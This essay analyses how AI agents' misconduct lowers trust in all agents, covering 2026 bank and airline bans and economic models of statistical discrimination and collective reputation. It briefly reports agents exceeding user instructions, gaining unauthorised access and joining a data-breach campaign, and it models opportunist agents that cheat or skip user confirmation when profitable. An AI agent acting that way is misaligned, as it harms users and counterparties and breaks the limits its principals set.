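# Collective reputation among AI agents: how one agent's misconduct lowers trust in the rest, and how well-behaved agents can be told apart

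## What the group penalty is and who bears it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts on someone's behalf, such as by buying goods, posting messages or submitting code. Some agents do harm, either because a criminal runs them or because they go beyond what anyone asked them to do. The websites, firms and people affected often become warier of agents in general, and they refuse agents that have done nothing wrong or subject them to extra checks. The group penalty is the worse treatment a well-behaved agent gets because others recognise it as an agent.

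In the autumn of 2026, Meta, OpenAI and others were promoting agents that could run everyday errands online, but several large companies shut those agents out. *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes at length a 17 October report on these cases by The Verge, a technology news site. JPMorgan Chase, the bank, and Charles Schwab, the brokerage, confirmed that they were blocking agents from customer accounts, and both cited security. Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets. Yelp, the review site, admitted only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Users also said that agents had stopped working on the sites of Cars.com and Amtrak, the US passenger railway. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Citigroup and Bank of America had imposed limits like JPMorgan's. On 11 November,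 United Airlines also banned bookings by agents, citing security and federal rules, according to *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (CBS News, 2026).

### One purchase, and what the shop can see of it

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy running shoes in size 42, for under $120, with delivery by Friday. This person is the user, meaning the person or organisation whose instructions the agent carries out. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent and through whose systems its actions reach others. The agent compares a few pairs on a shop's website, enters the user's name, address and card number, and places the order. The shop is the counterparty, meaning the party that receives the agent's action and decides whether to accept it. If the shop accepts the order, it charges the card and posts the shoes. If they are the wrong shoes,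 it has to deal with the return or the disputed payment.

When the shop decides, it can see the name on the card, the delivery address, the network address the order came from, and the speed and pattern of the visitor's clicks. It cannot see the user's instruction to the agent, so it cannot tell whether the user asked for these shoes or for cheaper ones. It also cannot tell whether the user approved the final price or what the agent had read on other sites along the way, and it normally cannot look up how the same agent behaved in another shop last week.

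How an agent gains access to a site affects whether the site can identify the agent or the person using it. When an operator runs one agent for thousands of users from its own machines, all their visits look alike until somebody logs in or pays. The internet company Cloudflare argued in November 2026 that sites see the agent but not the person, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). If a user gives the agent a password, however, it logs in as the user, and a bank that doesn't notice the automation sees only its customer. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, said in October that some agents use shared login details and read the screen to move money, and called those methods unsafe, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026).

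### The vocabulary, with a landlord

People distrusted whole groups because of one member's misconduct long before software existed. If one household of students wrecks a flat, for example, the landlord may ask the next student household for a double deposit.

The students' *collective reputation* is what the landlord expects of any student tenant, based on how student tenants have behaved in the past. *Spillover* is the change in the landlord's trust in other students after the one bad tenancy. The next student household pays double the deposit however tidy it is, and the extra deposit is its *group penalty*. The landlord is practising *statistical discrimination*, which means judging an individual partly by the average of its group because information about the individual is imperfect. This requires no dislike of students. The landlord learns very little from a twenty-minute viewing about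 how people will live, and so relies on the group average. With good references from earlier landlords, the landlord would rely on it less.

The same four terms apply when agents take the students' place and a shop or a bank takes the landlord's. But unlike two student households, which share little beyond being students, two agents may run on the same AI model, in which case a fault in one is evidence about the other. A group penalty may therefore be the best decision the counterparty can make with what it knows, even though it harms the well-behaved agent.

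### Why sites refuse agents

A company's refusal to let an agent in is a group penalty only when the company distrusts the agent because of what other agents have done. A company may also refuse agents because it wants to keep the customer relationship, and the income that comes with it, for itself, or its defences against bots may block them unintentionally. The reason matters to anyone running a well-behaved agent, because a clean record and proof of identity can reduce distrust but won't persuade a company that would refuse an agent however well it behaved. A useful test is whether the company would let this particular agent in if it were certain how the agent would behave.

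JPMorgan comes closest to passing that test. On 13 October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that admitting "just any outside agent" was too risky for clients and for the bank, and added, "You don't want rogue agents." Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*, sets the remark beside earlier incidents. In some of them, agents gained unauthorised access to a public service for Medicare statistics. In another, a criminal campaign, three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. Hong ties none of these incidents to Muse, Meta's personal agent, which the bank's ban also shuts out. However, the link between the incidents and Dimon's remark is Hong's, since Dimon mentions a risk but no specific incident in the remarks Hong quotes.

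According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios reported that some outside agents had reached customers' bank accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify this. If Axios is right, banks that bar every outside agent are imposing a group penalty, since they refuse all agents for the conduct of some. Part of JPMorgan's objection would apply even to a faultless agent, because giving any third party a password is a risk. The bank told Hong that it supports data sharing through open banking providers, which pass on account data with the customer's consent.

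Schwab's position is harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that the firm blocks agents that log in as clients but lets AI models connect by a route on which Schwab controls the login, and does not let them move money. That looks like distrust that the firm will relax where it has control. But Schwab may sincerely think an agent unsafe and also have commercial reasons to block it. The firm introduced its own AI assistant, Charley, in late September, and Cohen reports that fear of Muse had cut Schwab's share price by more than 6% in a single session.

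The money at stake is easiest to see in banking. Much of a bank's profit comes from customers who leave cash in accounts that pay no interest, and an agent could automatically move that cash to a better account. *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (TokenMoment, 2026) argues that banks fear this more than theft. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion of such deposits, a figure the article takes from the Financial Times. Paying an extra 1.5% a year to keep all of it would cost the banks about $24 billion a year. That is an upper bound, since it assumes every dollar would need the extra interest, and it shows that banks have a motive, not that they acted on it. Airlines and shops have a similar problem, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable seat or product skips the upgrades, extra baggage and advertisements. *The Amazon Effect* (Modern Retail,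 2025) reports that Amazon was resisting outside shopping agents while building its own as early as November 2025. Yelp's rule is the clearest commercial case, since it admits agents that pay and does not seem to consider their past conduct.

United Airlines gave several reasons for restricting third-party AI agents. Its statement, *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), warns that sharing login details exposes sensitive information and that agents may make unintended purchases or spend a customer's air miles. It also gives a legal reason unrelated to reputation. A human must acknowledge at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances, and an agent can't meet that requirement however well it behaves. The statement then points to banks and retailers that had taken similar steps and encourages other companies to consider the same, which suggests that refusals can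 spread from firm to firm without any new misconduct by agents. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) adds a commercial motive. It reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, does not want agents to become a new layer between the airline and its passengers, as online travel agencies did a generation ago, and that he says the volume of flight searches by bots already costs the airline money. Of all these reasons, only the worry about unintended actions could rest on what other agents have done, and United's statement cites no example.

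### Blocking by accident, and guilt by association

Sites sometimes block agents without having decided to. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, lists as one cause that sites mistake agents for scrapers, programs that copy a site's content in bulk. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, also notes that some agents trigger systems meant to catch scrapers and fraud. An accidental block looks the same from outside as a deliberate one, so the users who found that Amtrak no longer worked with their agents could not tell whether the railway had changed its rules or somebody had updated a filter. Even Delta's case is less clear than it first appeared, because Cross reports the airline as saying only that it has no partnership through which outside agents could book, which is not quite a ban.

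Yet the history of these filters also leads to distrust of agents. Many sites use reCAPTCHA, a Google service, to tell human visitors from bots. On 21 July 2025, a Google employee discussed agents at a session in Madrid of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The slides, *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), identify the presenter only by a company email address. The presenter reasoned that automation is heavily associated with abuse, so systems that fight abuse put a great deal of effort into detecting automation. Because agents are automation, the presenter called them "guilty by association."

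The slides don't say how often this happens, and they give the view of one supplier of such systems. But their reasoning changes how accidental blocking should be counted. An agent that fails a bot check is blocked because of what spammers and scrapers have done, though all it has in common with them is being automated. The shop owner who installed the check may not have considered agents at all, so for the owner the blocking is an accident. The engineers who tuned the check, however, were acting on the past conduct of automated visitors. If they know that it blocks honest agents and leave it unchanged, the blocking becomes a group penalty on all automated traffic, a larger group than agents alone.

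One aim on the presenter's slides is not to "penalize everyone for the bad actions of a few". To achieve this, the presenter proposes letting sites distinguish the users or customers behind an operator's traffic by pseudonym, so that each can build up its own record. The presenter also warns that "bad users drag down operator reputation". A group penalty can therefore arise within a single operator's service, where a careful user suffers for what a stranger did with the same agent.

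### Who loses

A well-behaved agent is of little use if counterparties deny it access, and its operator loses subscriptions and sales. The operator also loses a reason to be careful. Testing an agent, limiting what it can do and making it ask before it spends money all take effort, and that effort doesn't improve the agent's access if counterparties treat careful and careless agents alike.

Users lose the convenience they wanted, and sometimes more. Cross reports that United's revised contract lets the airline cancel any reservation that an unauthorised agent made or changed, so a traveller whose agent booked correctly may still have a ticket the airline can void. Barnum warned that customers who give agents their bank login may be liable for what the agents do, according to InternetUA.

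The counterparty also loses good business. Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by arguing, in Neely's summary, that turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it. Meta has an interest in saying so, but customers can go elsewhere, since firms in the same line of business have responded differently to much the same risks. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have agreed to let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of online shops to agents. In finance, the brokerage Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect outside agents that trade shares and make card purchases without approval of each transaction. The German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to AI models in August on stricter terms, under which users approve every trade and the AI cannot make payments or withdrawals.

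The loss from a refusal varies a good deal. Wurster said that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times in a week, and that few clients seemed interested in handing their credentials to one. Those numbers suggest Schwab currently gives up very little by refusing agents. But the count covers only attempts, and a client who knows the firm blocks agents has no reason to send one.

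### The decisions ahead

Someone deciding whether to admit agents first works out whether accepting an action is worthwhile, given the share of agents' actions that do harm, the gain from a good action and the loss from a bad one. The answer can go out of date, so they also need to consider how long a bad reputation lasts after the agents that earned it have gone, and how much an incident with one agent should count against the others. They then choose what to keep a record on, which might be the AI model, the operator, the individual agent or the user, and what proof of identity to require so that the record attaches to the right one.

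The operator of a well-behaved agent has to decide whether to declare it as an agent, since doing so may get it refused. A bad operator can also declare its agent, and can drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one. Operators and counterparties therefore have to consider whether a deposit, or some other loss from starting over, would make an identity worth keeping, and how much to trust a certificate or another party's word. When someone else's agent eventually causes a scandal, the operator has to decide what to say, and the counterparty has to decide whether to tighten its rules for everyone. The hardest decision is which of these measures to combine so that good and bad agents make different choices, because a counterparty can't otherwise tell them apart by what they choose.

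## Working out whether to accept an agent's action

The shop that receives the order for running shoes doesn't need a view on whether agents in general are trustworthy. It needs to know whether accepting this order is likely to leave it better off than refusing. Write v for what the shop gains from a good action, L for what it loses from a harmful one, and p for the chance of harm as the shop sees it. On average, accepting brings

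(1 − p) × v − p × L

and refusing brings nothing. The shop should therefore accept when the expression is above zero, which rearranges to

p < v / (v + L).

Suppose the shop makes $6 on a good order and loses $120 on a fraudulent one. Only the ratio matters, so v = 1 and L = 20 give the same limit, which is 1/21, or 4.76%. At that rate, the profit on twenty good orders exactly covers the loss on one fraudulent order.

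The limit falls quickly as the possible loss grows. A bank that would lose 1,000 times as much from a fraudulent transfer as it gains from a good one has a limit of 0.1%. JPMorgan and Walmart could therefore hold the same belief about agents and still decide differently, without either making a mistake.

The gain is also easy to overstate, because v is how much more the shop earns by accepting than by refusing. If seven in ten of the customers whose agents it turns away come back and buy in person, the shop loses only three in ten of those sales by refusing. Then v is 0.3 and the limit drops to about 1.5%, assuming that the fraudsters don't come back too. When Meta argues that a site which refuses an agent also refuses the customer behind it, it is in effect claiming that few would return.

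### The penalty, and what a check does to it

Suppose the shop believes that 6% of agents' actions are harmful. This is the base rate, the share of a group's actions that the counterparty believes are harmful. Accepting 1,000 agent actions would earn the shop 940 and lose it 1,200, so it refuses them all, including the 940 good ones. If it believes that only 1% of human visitors' orders are harmful, it accepts all of those. A faultless agent is refused too, because the shop's calculation includes nothing about the individual agent.

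*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one site in five refused a visitor that declared itself to be an AI agent. Most of those refusals disappeared when the same agent claimed to be a browser, so the sites were evidently reacting to the declared name. The measurement doesn't show whether they refused because they feared harm or for commercial reasons.

Now give the shop a check that 95% of good actions and 20% of harmful ones pass. Of 1,000 attempted actions, the check sorts them like this:

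| | Good | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempted | 940 | 60 | 6% |
| Pass the check | 893 | 12 | 1.3% |
| Fail the check | 47 | 48 | 50.5% |

An action that passes the check has a 12 in 905 chance of causing harm, or 1.3%, which is well below the limit. The shop accepts those 905 actions, earns 893 and loses 240. The net gain is 653, so the check is worth up to 0.65 per attempted action, or almost $4 if the profit on an order is $6. With the check, good agents lose 5% of their orders instead of all of them.

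The same check would not help a group with a much worse record. Good actions pass 4.75 times as often as harmful ones, so a pass brings the chance of harm within the limit only if the group's base rate is below about 19%. At a base rate of 25%, the chance of harm after a pass is still 6.6%, and the shop should refuse every action. The check is also of no use when the base rate is below about 0.3%, because the shop then does best to accept even the actions that fail.

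### How far an incident should move the estimate

The natural way to estimate the base rate is to count past actions. Statisticians often express a belief about a rate as a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where a and b are in effect the numbers of harmful and good actions seen so far. The estimated rate of harmful actions is a / (a + b). Each new harmful action adds one to a, and each new good one adds one to b. The larger the two counts, the less a new action changes the estimate.

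Suppose two groups of agents both have an estimated rate of 2%, but one has a short record, Beta(2, 98), and the other a long one, Beta(20, 980). After three incidents in each group, the estimate rises to 5/103, or 4.85%, for the first group and 23/1,003, or 2.29%, for the second. The shop's limit is 4.76%, so it should refuse the first group and keep accepting the second. It would take 30 incidents to push the second group past the limit.

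The first group is only just over the limit. Three more good actions would bring it back to 4.72%, but a shop that has started refusing agents sees no more good actions from them.

This calculation assumes that all the agents in a group share one rate of harm, so an incident with any of them is equally strong evidence about the rest. If the agents' rates were unrelated, an incident would count only against the agent that caused it. Most real groups lie in between, and agents that run on the same model are probably closer to sharing one rate. The shop can roughly allow for this by counting an incident with another agent in the group as a fraction of an incident. If each of the three incidents counts as half, the estimate for the thin-record group is 3.5/101.5, or 3.4%, and the shop still accepts. The decision about a young group can therefore depend on how alike its members are, which the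 shop may know little about.

The calculation also requires someone to count the good actions. If the three incidents came from 150 actions, the other 147 were good, and the estimate for the thin-record group is 5/250, or 2%, the same as before. Someone who hears about the three incidents but not the 147 uneventful actions would raise the estimate to 4.85%.

News coverage makes harmful actions look more common than they are, because journalists rarely report an agent's ordinary good actions, such as buying the right shoes. Suppose journalists reported half of all harmful actions and one in a hundred good ones. If 2% of all actions were harmful, just over half of those in the news would be. A counterparty that learns of an incident from the news should therefore ask how many actions agents took in total, and whether it could suffer the same kind of harm. A break-in to a company's network,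 for example, is weak evidence about how agents handle shoe orders. The counterparty should also count several articles about the same incident as one incident.

A shop's own records are usually a better basis, because they include the orders that went well. But they can understate harm. If a customer receives the wrong shoes and keeps them without complaining, the shop counts a harmful action as a good one.

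### When evidence about the individual is noisy

Economists have studied the same decision with employers in place of shops and job applicants in place of agents. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) begins with a traveller in a strange town choosing between dinner at the hotel and dinner elsewhere. If finding out about restaurants takes too much effort, always eating out is rational as long as the traveller believes the hotel is worse at least half the time. The shop's rule gives the same 50% limit when the stakes are equal (v = L).

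Phelps then supposes that an employer sees each applicant's test score, which equals the applicant's true quality plus a random error. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the employer's best estimate as a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × individual score.

The weight γ is the reliability of the test, which is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the scores. It is 1 for a perfect test and close to 0 for a very noisy one. The Beta calculation has the same form, because it also averages an earlier estimate with new observations and gives the observations more weight as they accumulate.

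The formula gives the size of the group penalty for an agent of known quality. Suppose that agents average 90 out of 100, human customers average 98, and γ is 0.25. An agent whose true quality is 99 will on average receive an estimate of 92.25, while a person of the same quality will receive 98.25. The penalty of 6 points is the 8-point difference between the group averages multiplied by 1 − γ. If γ rises to 0.9, the penalty shrinks to 0.8 points. A small operator can do little to change the average for all agents, but better evidence about its own agent reduces the weight given to that average.

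Low-quality agents gain from this averaging. One with a true quality of 70 receives an estimate of 85. Aigner and Cain don't call this economic discrimination because each group as a whole gets what its average merits, even though every member of the lower group gets less than an equally able member of the other. Phelps is less comfortable with the result and ends by remarking that discrimination "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

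Noise can also exclude a group that is no worse than another, if the group's average is outside the limit. Aigner and Cain describe an extreme case in which two groups have identical abilities and employers hire only people they expect to be above average. The test is perfect for one group and useless for the other, so employers hire half of the first group and nobody from the second. Similarly, suppose people and agents both had a base rate of 6%, which is outside the shop's limit, but the shop's check worked only on people, perhaps because it relies on how a human hand moves a mouse. The shop would accept 905 of every 1,000 human orders and none from agents. If both base rates were 2%, which is inside the limit, the noise would help agents instead, because the shop would accept all of them and turn away the people who failed the check.

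Agents may make this noise worse by protecting their users' privacy. *Private Again* (2026) argues that a shopping agent can withhold the personal data that sellers use to set discriminatory prices, including stand-ins for race such as a postcode. If that works, sellers can no longer judge the buyer by demographic group. But Aigner and Cain's formula implies that a seller with less evidence about an individual gives more weight to the group average, which is now the average for agents.

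Aigner and Cain add that a cautious employer pays less to allow for the uncertainty that remains after a test, so the group with the noisier test earns less even if both groups are equally able. They doubt that this reduction could be large, because big firms can absorb a few mistakes, less cautious employers would bid for the undervalued workers, and a large reduction would create a market for better tests. They conclude that statistical theories probably don't explain most discrimination in labour markets.

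Aigner and Cain also doubted that employers would go on believing something false about a group, because competitors with more accurate beliefs would profit from the mistake. Likewise, if some shops overestimate the harm from agents, shops that admit agents should win their customers. They allow one exception, when all current and potential employers make the same error. Websites may be closer to that exception than employers were. According to *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, a few intermediaries set the refusals it measured, so one mistaken default can affect many sites, including competitors.

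### Refusals that make themselves correct

Phelps took the difference between the groups as given. *The Theory of Discrimination* (Arrow, 1971) shifted the explanation to employers' beliefs, and *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) sets out the model step by step. An employer pays a fixed cost to test each worker for a skilled job and pays the skilled wage only to those who pass. If few members of a group are skilled, the employer pays for many tests to find one skilled worker, and competition among employers passes that cost on as a lower wage. Suppose skilled work is worth 10 and a test costs 2. The wage is then 7.5 for a group in which 80% are skilled, and 5 for a group in which 40% are. The lower wage gives members of the second group less reason to train, so fewer of them do, which confirms the employer's low opinion of the group.

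In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) keep wages equal and let employers set a different pass mark for each group. An employer deciding whether to give a worker a demanding job uses another form of the shop's rule. The employer compares the ratio of gain to loss with the odds that the worker is unqualified, given the group and the test score. A worse opinion of the group leads to a higher pass mark. The worker's reward for training is the extra pay multiplied by how much training raises the chance of getting the job. That reward disappears if the mark is so high that nobody passes or so low that everybody does.

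The effect is easy to reproduce with agents. Suppose that 1% of a careful operator's actions and 40% of a careless operator's actions are harmful, a gap chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Taking care costs an operator 10 cents per attempted action, each accepted action earns the operator $1, and shops use the check described above.

If all operators are careful, the base rate is 1% and shops accept whatever passes the check. They then accept 94% of a careful agent's actions and 65% of a careless one's, so care earns about 29 cents per attempt. This is more than the 10 cents care costs, and operators stay careful. If shops instead believe that all operators are careless, they put the base rate at 40%. The chance of harm after a pass is then 12%, and shops refuse everything. Care now earns nothing, so operators stop paying for it and the shops' belief is correct. The operators, the costs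 and the check are the same in both cases. With these numbers, shops accept passing actions only if they believe that at least 54% of agents' actions come from careful operators.

Coate and Loury show that the belief that nobody in a group is qualified always confirms itself if nobody can become qualified for free, and that employers and workers are both better off with the more favourable of two self-confirming beliefs. No single employer can cause the change, even one that understands the problem perfectly, because workers don't know which employer they will meet. In the agents' case, if one site in 100 began accepting actions that passed, care would earn an operator only 0.3 cents per attempt, and the site would lose slightly more than the profit on one good order for every action agents attempted. If agents spread their actions evenly, 35 of the 100 sites would have to change together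 before care paid for itself.

A law could force the change, but Coate and Loury find that this may backfire. The rule they studied requires employers to promote both groups at the same rate. Under some conditions it removes the stereotype, but under others employers keep doubting one group and comply by lowering its pass mark, which again reduces the reward for training. A law that made shops accept agents as often as people could have the same result if shops complied by accepting agents without checking them.

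The problem is harder in a later model by Craig, because both employers and workers must invest before either side gains, and policies aimed at only one side achieve little. Similarly, an operator gains nothing from a careful agent at a bank that offers agents no safe way to connect, and the bank has little reason to build one if it expects agents to be careless.

### What carries over to agents

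Aigner and Cain's formula applies to agents almost unchanged, because it requires only noisy evidence and a group average. Arrow's argument and Coate and Loury's apply only to the extent that the developer and the operator choose an agent's quality and respond to the reward for care. In a 1983 model by Lundberg and Startz, which Fang and Moro also describe, that reward depends on γ, the reliability of the test. Workers invest in proportion to γ, so they would invest just over a quarter as much when γ is 0.25 as when it is 0.9.

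Workers in these models train once and stay trained, but a developer can change an agent's quality with an update. Part of the agent's record then comes from software that is no longer running. Updates also let operators respond much faster than a generation of workers could when careful work is better rewarded.

The self-confirming models don't fit criminals, who run agents to do harm and won't become careful even if shops reward care. Suppose criminals account for 5 of the 6 percentage points in the shop's base rate. Even if every honest operator made its agents faultless, the rate would only fall to 5%, and the shop would still refuse every agent. Phelps's model fits this part of the problem better, because the criminals' share is a given and honest agents need a check that tells them apart from criminals' agents.

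Dislike of AI may also cause worse treatment, and neither family of models includes it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players presented as AI in mixed groups earned about 18% less per round than players presented as human (£0.725 against £0.879). They were part of the final agreement almost as often (83.5% of rounds against 88.2%), so most of the gap came from smaller shares. The other players may have expected an AI to settle for less, which would be statistical discrimination based on expected bargaining behavior rather than expected harm. Or they may have preferred that the money go to a person, in which case better evidence about an agent's conduct would not close the gap.

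Agents differ from workers most in that one operator can run a large share of them. Fang and Moro observe that a worker who trains also raises employers' opinion of everyone else in the group, but isn't rewarded for this benefit to others. In Coate and Loury's model, each worker is too small to affect that opinion noticeably. A small operator has just as little effect on the reputation of agents, but a large one can change it. If one company runs half of all agent traffic and cuts its rate of harm from 6% to 1%, the base rate for all agents falls from 6% to 3.5%. Once the shop learned of the change, it would accept every agent without a check, including those of competitors that had spent nothing on care.

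## How a bad reputation outlasts the agents that earned it

The models of Arrow and of Coate and Loury explain how low expectations of a group can be self-fulfilling, but in these models the group would escape as soon as everyone expected better of it. Because the models leave out the group's history, they don't explain why earlier members' conduct should hold back newcomers who had no part in it. The economist Jean Tirole took up that question in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993), with corruption as the main example. Tirole wanted to know why one country's civil service stays clean while another's stays corrupt for generations, and thought it futile to attribute the difference to culture or race.

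### A group whose members come and go

In Tirole's model, each member of a group meets a new counterparty every period, say every month. The counterparty gives the member either a valuable job that is exposed to cheating or a less valuable one in which cheating does less damage. Two financial firms already offer these jobs to AI agents. Robinhood offers the exposed one, and Scalable Capital, where users approve every trade, offers the safer one.

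Suppose the counterparty gains v by giving an honest agent the valuable job instead of the safer one, and loses L by giving the valuable job to a cheat. It should offer the valuable job if the chance of cheating is below v / (v + L), which is also the shop's rule for accepting an order.

Some members of a group are honest even when it hurts them, and some always cheat. The rest are opportunists, who do whatever benefits them more over time. Among AI agents, those run by criminals always cheat, and the opportunists are those whose operators are careful only if it benefits them.

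If an agent has ever cheated, the counterparty finds out with probability x. Otherwise, the agent's record looks clean. (Tirole first lets x rise with each further offence, by less each time, and then holds it constant to study persistence.) The counterparty also can't see how long an agent has been around, so a newcomer's empty record looks the same as a veteran's spotless one. Every month some agents leave and are replaced by newcomers with the same mix of types.

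The example below uses invented numbers. The counterparty's stakes are v = 1 and L = 20, so its limit is again 4.76%.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | share of agents that are always honest | 58% |
| β | share that always cheat | 2% |
| ω | share that are opportunists | 40% |
| λ | chance that an agent is still in use next month | 0.9 |
| x | chance that a counterparty discovers past cheating | 0.5 |
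| G | an opportunist's monthly gain from cheating, in either job | 1 |
| W | what the valuable job earns an agent each month beyond the safer one | 6 |
| δ | weight an opportunist gives to next month's earnings (λ × 0.99 for impatience) | 0.891 |

### Two states that sustain themselves

Suppose that all the opportunists are honest. Of every 100 agents, only 2 cheat. A tenth of those cheats are new and have nothing on record, and half of the others escape notice, so a cheat looks clean with probability 1 − λx, or 0.55. On average, then, 1.1 cheats look clean alongside 98 agents that don't cheat, and a clean-looking agent cheats with probability 1.1%. Counterparties offer it the valuable job. In general they do so if

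β(1 − λx) / [α + ω + β(1 − λx)] < v / (v + L).

An opportunist that starts cheating gains G every month. From the following month it also loses W whenever a counterparty discovers its past. Since further offences don't make discovery any likelier, it has no reason to stop once it has started. It therefore stays honest if

G < δxW.

In the example, δxW is 2.67 and G is 1, so honesty pays and the high-trust state sustains itself.

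Now suppose that all the opportunists cheat and counterparties give everyone the safer job. There are 42 cheats, of which 23.1 look clean, alongside 58 honest agents. A clean-looking agent now cheats with probability 28.5%, so the counterparties are right to be cautious. The low-trust state requires

(β + ω)(1 − λx) / [α + (β + ω)(1 − λx)] > v / (v + L).

The opportunists are also acting sensibly, because a clean record no longer benefits them. An opportunist stays honest when it expects its record to win counterparties' trust later, and counterparties will give that trust only if they expect other opportunists to be honest too. The 58 honest agents bear the group penalty, since each misses the extra 6 a month that the valuable job would bring.

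### One bad month

Suppose trust is high and the gain from cheating jumps for one month, perhaps because a holiday sale rewards shopping agents that skip asking the user to confirm. All the opportunists cheat that month, and the next month the gain returns to its usual level.

The opportunists that took part now have a record of cheating that counterparties discover half the time, whatever the agents do next, so they lose nothing by cheating again. But a tenth of them leave every month, and one might expect trust to return as they go.

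To give trust its best chance, Tirole supposes that every opportunist that arrives after the bad month is honest. After t months, a fraction λᵗ of the old opportunists remains. The clean-looking agents then consist of

- cheats: β(1 − λx) + ω(1 − x)λᵗ
- honest agents: α + ω(1 − λᵗ)

and the chance of cheating is the first line divided by the sum of the two.

| Months after the bad month | Chance that a clean-looking agent cheats |
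|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% |
| 6 | 13.3% |
| 12 | 7.2% |
| 16 | 5.0% |
| 17 | 4.6% |
| Long run | 1.1% |

Even on this optimistic assumption, counterparties withhold the valuable job for 16 months. Tirole calls the last month of distrust T, so T = 16 here.

An opportunist that arrives in the first month can work this out. If it cheats, it gains 1 a month straight away. If it stays honest, its clean record earns nothing until month 17, and from then on is worth at most xW, or 3 a month. Allowing for impatience and the chance of leaving, 16 months of cheating are worth 7.7 to it and all the later rewards of honesty 4.3, so it cheats. Tirole's condition for this is

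G(1 + δ + … + δᵀ⁻¹) > xδᵀW / (1 − δ).

The condition is stricter than necessary because the left side omits what a cheat gains after month T. Newcomers may therefore prefer to cheat even when the condition narrowly fails.

The opportunists that arrive a month later find, as the first arrivals did, that every older agent has cheated, and they make the same choice. So does every later cohort. The count of 16 months never starts, and the chance of cheating stays at 28.5% long after the last agent involved in the bad month has gone. Olken (2008) summarizes the intuition in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, notes for economics students at MIT: "if collective reputation is bad, new untainted people cannot distinguish themselves."

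This trap is harder to escape than Coate and Loury's, because a shared change of expectations is not enough. Even a newcomer certain that all the other newcomers would be honest would do better by cheating, because it would wait too long to be trusted. The high-trust state was possible alongside the low-trust one until the bad month ruled it out. The journal version, Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), therefore presents stereotypes as a product of history rather than of a choice between equilibria.

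### Why a short crackdown fails

A month of strict enforcement doesn't undo the damage of a month of cheating. If the authorities or the large platforms make cheating unprofitable for one month, opportunists behave during that month, but at least 15 months of distrust remain afterwards. Tirole's condition then applies with T − 1 in place of T. In the example, the gains from cheating are worth 7.5 and the rewards of honesty 4.9, so the opportunists go back to cheating.

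If we extend the same arithmetic and count everything a cheat gains, the crackdown would have to last seven months before an agent could do better by being honest than by cheating. That is most of the average agent's ten-month life. Burguet, Ganuza and Montalvo (2016) draw a similar lesson for governments in their survey, *The microeconomics of corruption*. A temporary rise in corruption, such as one during a housing bubble, can have lasting effects, while a policy against corruption has to stay in force long enough for the group to rebuild its reputation.

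Tirole calls the asymmetry between fast damage and slow repair an example, not a general result. It is also purely theoretical, with no supporting data, and corruption may persist for other reasons. Corrupt officials tend to appoint corrupt successors. Burguet and colleagues describe another explanation, in which inspectors with limited resources catch a smaller share of offenders when offences are common. A security team could face the same difficulty if it had to investigate a thousand incidents with agents instead of ten.

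In Tirole's model, counterparties know the mix of types and judge the group correctly, and they stay distrustful because the cheating continues. Real counterparties can misjudge a group. According to Burguet and colleagues, a study by Olken found very little correlation between the corruption that people near a road project suspected and an estimate of the actual corruption. If websites keep distrusting agents whose conduct has improved, Tirole's trap isn't the cause, and better counts of good and harmful actions could correct the mistake. Such counts would only show that the distrust is justified if agents are still careless because care earns them nothing.

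### Records that show everything or nothing

The trap depends on records that counterparties can partly see. If counterparties never discovered past cheating, no agent would have a reason to protect its own record, let alone the group's. In the example, agents no longer benefit from honesty, even in the high-trust state, once x falls below about 19%. Many AI agents may be in that position now. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) observes that most systems of agents treat every interaction as the first and keep no memory of past conduct, so they cannot build trust.

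At the other extreme, a counterparty that sees everything an agent has done doesn't need the group average, so one agent's misconduct doesn't lower its trust in the others. The trap disappears well before that point. If x rises from 50% to 70%, the minimum period of distrust after the bad month falls from 16 months to 11, and a newcomer that expects others to be honest does better by being honest too. Above about 92%, the bad month does no lasting harm, because counterparties recognise enough of the agents that took part.

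Long before computers, traders raised x by passing on news about one another. Olken gives the example of the Maghribi traders, a network of Jewish merchants who shared information about the people they dealt with, so that a trader who cheated one member lost the business of every member.

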